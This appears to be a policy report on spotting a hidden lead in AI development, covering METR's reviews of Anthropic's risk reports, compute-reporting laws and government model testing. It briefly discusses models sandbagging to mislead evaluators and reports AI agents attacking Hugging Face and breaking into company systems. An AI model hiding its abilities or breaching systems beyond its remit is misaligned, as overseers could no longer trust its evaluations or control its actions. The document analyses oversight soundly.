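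The result is close to what Kokotajlo and Ball proposed in 2024, which was to tell the public about an advance but not how the developer achieved it. Their proposal works best when the advance is a test score, because outsiders can understand a score without knowing how the model was trained. The speed of research is harder to separate from the methods behind it. METR had to infer it from the company's internal workings, and said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Other readers therefore could not have settled the question by seeing the evidence, but they could have debated it.

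Cotra (2026) raised this concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, before the study came out. Auditing works well when a company makes standard claims that somebody can confirm or refute. The study of how humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods of measurement, so Cotra thinks the evidence itself should be public rather than filtered through the opaque judgment of a few evaluators. Mowshowitz would accept the redactions in exchange for getting the study at all. But he also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would put the evidence before legislators, ideally without handing it to competitors.

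Even with the redactions, the study changed the minds of well-informed outsiders. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Before the study, Kokotajlo was the most bullish of Lifland's team, with a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Afterwards, the whole team thought this would probably happen in 2027. Mowshowitz was not very surprised, because the companies had publicly said much the same thing, and six weeks earlier Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's contribution was to persuade people who had discounted the companies' statements.

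### A factor of 2, in public and in private

METR also compared the public and private versions of a claim in Anthropic's risk report, which was published on 14 August 2026 and covered February to July. In the public version, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI but said it had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

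METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public statement was not false, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have learned that the company thought the true figure might be above 2.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating that research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was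 low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Twelve weeks had passed between the August report and METR's review, enough time for a leader moving at twice the ordinary speed to gain nearly three months on its rivals.

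Anthropic's tests were also becoming less useful for judging the risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the public version, reports that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

### Earlier reviews and their limits

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. The reviews differ in how much METR saw and how much the public could see.

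| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, other internal documents, written answers and interviews | Small parts of Anthropic's report |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's February report and some non-public material | Internal test suites, monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey, apart from summaries |
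| October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal August report only | Nothing in METR's review |
| November 2026 | Speed of research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the October 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" asking it to confirm the assumptions METR's assessment would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic also invited METR to judge the redactions in the public version of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers how extensive the redactions were, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. METR found the redactions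 reasonable. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed between generations.

This process depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty. METR said at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review, and that it expected verification to become more important. A false answer on the checklist or a model hiding its ability might well have gone unnoticed. Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would rarely gain anything by pretending to be weaker. METR disagreed, because such a model might want to mislead researchers about longer-term trends.

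Outside review was better at catching weak reasoning. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the evidence in the company's report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research, and six months later METR reported such an acceleration. But METR noted in the full review that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to withhold its internal tests and monitoring.

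The terms of these reviews have also varied. Anthropic could have vetoed the October 2026 review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, expected different terms in future. Across the reviews, redactions were light when the subject was whether a model might sabotage its developer and heaviest when it was how fast the developer was improving its models. That makes commercial sense, because competitors learn little from a safety finding. But this kind of review therefore reveals least about research speed, which rivals and governments would most need to know to spot a hidden lead.

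### Google DeepMind's different yardstick

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

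Each of the two findings compares a company with its own past, so they can't show that Anthropic was pulling ahead. Suppose one developer goes from gaining 10 points a year on a common scale to gaining 20, while another has been gaining 20 all along. They are now moving equally fast, but the first would report a doubling and the second no speed-up. This is roughly what happened with OpenAI and Anthropic, if nostalgebraist's reading of the public index is right. A test for acceleration since October 2025 would miss OpenAI's, which came a year earlier. Neither rate shows who is ahead, because that also depends on where each company started.

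Two companies could also base their indices on different benchmarks or assumptions about difficulty, and so get different speed-ups from identical models. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's analysis shows how much such choices can matter even within one company's data. Figures on coding are also hard to compare. In its August report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Google DeepMind could say something similar about its code while still needing people for most of the changes.

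Google DeepMind's account became harder to interpret a month later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at the lab, had called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a company could need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, and its index would still rise in a straight line. Or the situation may have changed in between. An outsider with only the company's own summary can't tell which explanation is correct.

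A fair comparison would run the same tests on both companies' unreleased models, date the models by the same rule and measure both speed-ups from the same starting period. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted a common process once, in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it marked, redacted information had not been important to its conclusions. But that pilot was about AI agents operating outside their developers' control, and a shared study of research speed would need the kind of evidence from the companies that Anthropic was least willing to publish.

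## Laws that make developers report computing power

METR learned only what Anthropic agreed to show it. A law can require disclosure. Most laws on advanced AI use training compute as their starting point, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Among the main American and European rules, only the EU's AI Act now makes developers report a compute figure, which they give to the regulator in confidence. California and New York use compute mainly to decide which companies and models their laws cover.

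### How to count training compute

The European Commission (2025) sets out two methods in its guidelines on the AI Act. The first works from the model. For a typical large language model,

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 reflects the work done on each token. Every parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. A model with 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters (200 billion) and 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens (20 trillion) therefore takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

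The second method works from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*.

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the length of the training run in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak speed and *U* is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second. They reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about three days and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 29 days.

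Compute is a better measure than parameter count alone because it also reflects how much text a model was trained on. In the Commission's worked examples, training a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, while training one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>, because the smaller model was trained on eleven times as much text.

Each method depends on facts that outsiders usually lack. The first needs the size of the model and of its training data, and assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. If it uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, counting them all overstates the compute tenfold. The second method needs the utilisation, and a guess of 50% gives an answer 2.5 times as high as a guess of 20%. But anyone who knows how many chips a company has and how long it ran them can set an upper limit on the compute, because utilisation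 can't exceed 100%.

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities and estimate the total to within 30%. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute used for safety tests, exploratory research, failed experiments with artificial data, and the training of any other model whose outputs the new one learned from.

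Reinforcement learning makes these details more important, because a model generates many attempts and may learn from only a few. As calculated above, generating a token takes about 2*P* operations and training on it takes 6*P*. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one, it uses 26*P* operations for each token it trains on. The short formula counts only 6*P*, missing about three-quarters of the total. The Commission's rule on discarded examples appears to cover this case.

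### What the rules require

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was the first American attempt to make developers report computing power. It required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), the order also covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified, then proposed a standing rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

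Under the proposed rule, summarised in Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, then answered follow-up questions. The threshold for a cluster was 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, the peak speed of the 100,000 chips in the example above. Any cluster over that threshold could therefore train a model large enough to be reported in about a month. This was the best of the American designs for detecting a hidden lead, because a company would have had to declare such a cluster even if it disclosed no model.

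The Bureau had not made its rule final when President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect. Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI relies on voluntary cooperation and does not require licensing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

| Rule | Compute threshold | What developers report | Who sees it | Status in early December 2026 |
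|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Training plans, security, safety test results, large clusters | US government | Rescinded January 2025 |
| Proposed Commerce Department rule | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for a model; 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for a cluster | Plans for the next six months, every quarter | US government | Never in force |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Estimated compute and how the developer calculated it, within two weeks | European Commission; the public gets a list of models | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
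| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Safety framework; report at release; risk from internal use, usually every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | The public sees the first two; a state office sees the rest | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours; also major owners | The public sees the framework and release report; a state office sees the rest | Starts 1 January 2027 |

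The EU requires a developer to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission could therefore hear of a strong model months before its release. Under Article 52 of the Act, the Commission must publish a list of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, while protecting trade secrets. A rival reading the list would learn that a model had crossed the threshold, but not whether its training had used twice that much compute or a hundred times as much.

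The duty may not cover a model that never goes on sale. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The European Commission tells developers to notify it of models they train "with a view to placing" them on the market, so a company that meant to keep a model for its own research could argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission.

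Upgrades may also go unreported. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Once a company has notified the Commission of that model, it apparently does not have to do so again when further training makes the model much stronger, although it must keep assessing the risks.

The European Commission has had strong powers to follow up since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions recent delays to the Act, but these concern high-risk AI systems, not the rules for general-purpose models.

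The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies even to models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Because the summary is about risk, a company could describe its precautions at length and reveal little about how far ahead it is. Only officials with a specific need may read the summary.

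California's definitions leave out some of the companies most likely to hide an AI lead. A developer counts as "large" only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A secretive, well-funded laboratory with no products to sell would not meet that threshold, however many chips it owned. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to give the state a summary of its internal use.

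The incident rules are also narrow. Most of the incidents that California counts involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. IFP found that OpenAI would have had no duty to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face, probably for this reason. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. For a company large enough to be required to provide the summaries, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

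New York copied most of this, including both thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the differences. Large developers that are privately held must identify everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new state office may share the internal-use summaries with other government agencies, whereas California's law expressly permits sharing incident and employee reports but does not mention the summaries. The New York office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to ask for compute figures without a new law.

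Illinois's recently approved SB 315 requires third-party evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. California and New York only require developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators.

### Whether federal law will replace the state rules

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, so far with little effect on these laws. In January 2026 the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created a team to challenge state AI laws in court. The government apparently made its first such challenge when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

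Congress could override the states more directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June under which federal law would displace state laws for three years. The draft would also create national requirements for frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's sponsors then introduced a separate bill on advanced AI, described in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would override state laws and let the federal government stop a model's release.

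No federal statute appears to have overridden the California or New York law by early December 2026. A federal replacement would not necessarily reduce openness, since it could require compute figures, which neither state does, and apply the same duties nationwide. But if Congress removed the state laws and put little in their place, the government would lose its only mandatory regular reports on internal models.

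### Employees who report a hidden project

A false compute figure is hard to tell from a true one, so these laws depend partly on employees who know the real figure and report the discrepancy. California's new whistleblower protection applies to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would include a member of a safety team, but might not include an engineer who schedules training runs and notices an enormous undeclared one. Late amendments also removed contractors, according to the California Assembly analysis.

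A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A large lead over other developers does not meet either condition by itself. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53, but that law would not help much if the company had a large hidden lead and had complied with SB 53.

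The law gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. A company may not use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

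SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. Kokotajlo expected a secret project to involve a few people in the executive branch. In that case, a government contract could weaken the protection for an employee who wanted to tell someone else about the project.

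CSIS notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protection. The EU's AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations, and it promises to keep the information confidential.

### What a compute figure says about capability

Compute roughly indicates how capable a model is, but as methods improve, the same capability takes less compute. If efficiency triples every year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, a result that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after.

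Algorithms may now be improving much faster inside a leading company. Cotra read METR's study as suggesting that Anthropic's algorithms might be improving two to three times as fast as before. If the old pace was 3-fold a year, the new one would be between 9-fold (3<sup>2</sup>) and 27-fold (3<sup>3</sup>). This is a rough inference, but it makes a big difference to a reporting threshold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same result after one year | After two years |
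|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 27-fold | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

Outsiders can adjust reported compute figures for publicly known efficiency improvements. If a method published last year doubled efficiency, a regulator can count each FLOP this year as two. This adjustment misses methods that the leader has kept secret, which are the most likely source of a hidden lead. Two companies could report identical compute figures even if one had a model several times more efficient.

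The American laws' compute thresholds may already be too high to cover most new Claude models. By Sam McCandlish's count, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If his count includes all the compute that the California law counts, those models are not "frontier models" under that law, and Anthropic would owe no internal-use summary for them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it is more likely to cover them.

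Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can further weaken the link between compute and capability. If the 200-billion-parameter model above, which took 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, generates a trillion tokens of training text, that takes about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Training a new 20-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including that trillion, takes another 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The Commission's rules count both amounts, so the new model's total is about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a sixth of the EU threshold, although it may have gained much of the larger model's capability.

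Distillation is less of a problem for identifying the leader than for judging how close its rivals are, because somebody first had to train the stronger model. A company or state that had copied a leading model's abilities would be more capable than its reported computing power suggested. IFP considers the distillation of American models serious enough to recommend action by several federal agencies.

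A training compute figure also leaves out inference, the compute a developer uses to run a finished model. The 100,000 chips in the example could train the 200-billion-parameter model in about a week. Afterwards, even at 4% utilisation, they could generate ten million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies to work at once, each producing 100 tokens a second. A company with a tenth of the chips might report the same training compute but be able to run only a tenth as many copies. A report on clusters, like the one the Commerce Department proposed, would show this difference.

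### Could software alone produce a large lead?

Stix and colleagues describe a software-driven loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. This loop would let a company pull ahead without buying more chips. Whether it speeds up or dies down depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and every doubling makes the AI researchers twice as productive. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 75% as long, and six doublings (a 64-fold gain) take about 20 months. If each needs 2.5 times as much, it takes 25% longer than the last, and the same gain takes more than five and a half years. This multiplier is uncertain, and a modest change in it can make the difference between a dramatic lead and a gradual improvement.

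The main reply is that research needs experiments, which require compute. An AI researcher may think of a thousand changes to a training method, but someone has to train models to see which work. How much this limits progress depends on how well extra labour can substitute for extra experiments.

Let *L* be research labour and *K* be compute for experiments, each relative to its present level. Cotra's calculation for Anthropic assumed that the two were equally important, so that research speed was √(*LK*). A more pessimistic formula is

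2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*),

in which each input is nearly useless without the other. The table holds *K* at 1, meaning no new compute for experiments.

| Research labour | Speed if labour partly replaces experiments | Speed if labour needs experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | Just under 2 times |

Under the pessimistic formula, adding AI researchers can at most double the speed. Under the other, a workforce a thousand times larger gives a 32-fold speed-up, although diminishing returns to ideas would reduce this. Neither formula fully captures the feedback. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments of a given kind, which loosens the limit. But researchers may also need larger experiments as their models grow, because some methods that improve small models don't work on large ones.

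The evidence doesn't settle which formula is closer. IFP cites an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. But IFP also notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in overall AI progress. IFP thinks full automation might only sustain the current trend, or that gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier ones. METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is better evidence that AI can speed up research. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the estimate doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

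If experiments are the bottleneck, a regulator should want to know how much compute a company uses for them. The European Commission's guidelines let developers leave exploratory research out of the compute they report, even when it leads to more efficient training. A company could move half its chips from serving customers to running experiments without changing the figure it must report to the Commission. A breakdown of compute by use would show such a move, but none of the laws in force in Europe, California or New York specifically requires one.

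### Thresholds as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that officials need some initial way to decide which developers the rules should cover. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins, but can test its capabilities only afterwards. A threshold also spares thousands of small companies from rules that make no sense for them. And a model can deliberately do badly on a test, but it can't change how much compute its developer used to train it.

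The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and does not rely on it alone. A developer above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, including after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. This makes the European threshold a reasonable first filter. The American state laws have no comparable way to cover a powerful model trained with compute below their thresholds. The European approach still depends on somebody noticing the model, which is difficult if it is secret.

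A sharp threshold may encourage companies to stay just under it. The 30% margin makes this easier in Europe, since a developer could report 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A threshold set well below the frontier would reduce the problem, because a company trying to build the world's strongest model would struggle to stay under it. It would also mean more paperwork for developers who are nowhere near the lead, but if they only have to report a few numbers, that burden seems small compared with the benefit of making a leading project harder to miss.

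Lawmakers also have to decide whether to raise or lower the reporting threshold over time. Lowering it as algorithms improve keeps it covering models of a given capability, which suits laws about dangerous abilities such as hacking. A threshold that rises with spending, so that it covers only the few largest projects, suits a search for a hidden leader, provided that the leader is still spending the most.

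The Commission can change its threshold without a new Act, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. If efficiency improves ninefold each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train at the time of one review could be matched using about a ninth as much by the next.

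## Government testing of frontier models and the 2026 dispute over access

Compute figures suggest what a developer could build, but a model has to be tested to find out what it can do. The United States and Britain have each set up a government body to do this testing. Both rely on developers to volunteer their models, whereas the European Commission can demand access under the AI Act. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. It reportedly dropped the request in October, but the episode showed that one government can easily cut another off from a shared evaluation.

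### What the American and British testers do

The US government tests frontier models through a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the second half of 2026, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published tests carry the older name.

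According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. It also tests the systems of "adversary" countries and assesses the state of international competition, so part of its job is to work out who is ahead, at least for the US government.

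CAISI first reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026. The new agreements allow testing both before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, but this seems to be optional.

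Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Leading developers have let it test models before release, again voluntarily, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

Nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its joint exercises began with Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone could download, and later covered several languages and AI agents. They mainly aimed to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and get consistent results, which any shared evaluation requires. The exercises did not compare the leading developers' unreleased models.

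In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published comparisons with other models. This let both governments see how two rival companies' newest models performed on the same tests.

### Testing Chinese models without permission

CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. It can download the model, run it on its own computers, remove the safeguards and keep its test questions private. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can follow Chinese progress without the companies' help.

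CAISI usually reports its results by naming an American model of similar ability. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That made it roughly equal to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. CAISI (2026) later judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025.

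The DeepSeek test combined nine benchmarks from five areas into a single score. Digital Today reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 200 points more than Kimi K2.5, the previous best Chinese model, and that a 200-point lead makes a model three times more likely to solve a task. This presumably means that the odds triple, because a model that solves half of its tasks can't triple its success rate. Tripling the odds would raise a 50% chance to 75%, and a 10% chance to 25%.

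CAISI's gaps are larger than the average of about four months that Epoch AI reported for open-weight models in May 2026. Part of the difference may come from CAISI's interest in hacking, where Epoch AI also found a longer lag. CAISI also isn't neutral, because one of its official tasks is to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Its results may still be right, but they would be more convincing if an institute in another country had repeated the tests.

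Some of the hacking tests also measure partial progress. CAISI's test of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, which records how many milestones a model reaches on the way to a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June. Counting milestones helps provide early warning because a model may get steadily further before it completes a single attack.

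All of this shows only the minimum a Chinese developer can do. A company may have a stronger model that it hasn't released, and a secret state project would have no reason to publish its weights. The six-month gap also depends on release dates, so the actual gap would be smaller if Z.ai waited longer to release GLM-5.2 than OpenAI waited to release GPT-5.2.

### How the dispute unfolded

The background to the dispute is an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the federal government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order did not mention allied governments.

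An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic has recently gained about 29 points a year on its own index. At that pace, a 90-day head start amounts to about 7 points, a 30-day one to 2.4, and a 14-day one to about 1.

Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. The company said in its announcement that only certain American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

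On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

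Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. OpenAI's response is less clear because it declined to comment. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

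The consequences for Britain depended on the model. Once Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models were on sale, British testers could presumably use them like any other customer, so they lost time and perhaps access to a version without safeguards. But British officials had no way to measure Mythos 5.1 themselves, though they knew it existed, because it was not on sale.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report the next day and said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. It described the change as a softer attitude to international safety work. If the report is right, the companies can share their models with Britain but don't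 have to, and the White House can still ask them to stop.

### A review framework that few people have read

The dispute would be easier to judge if the American rules were public. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and spies on foreign ones, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking ability.

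*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration finished the framework on 1 August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The administration then showed the document to selected technology companies. It mostly left out smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026).

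More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish its framework for testing AI models. They argued that secrecy helped the biggest companies, which knew the rules while everybody else had to guess. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had still not published it. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had already criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

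The advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a records request and then sued. The government released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead counsel said it would continue the case and expected to agree on a timetable for further releases.

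The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises an objection other than secrecy, which is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests adding federally funded research centres as independent assessors, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

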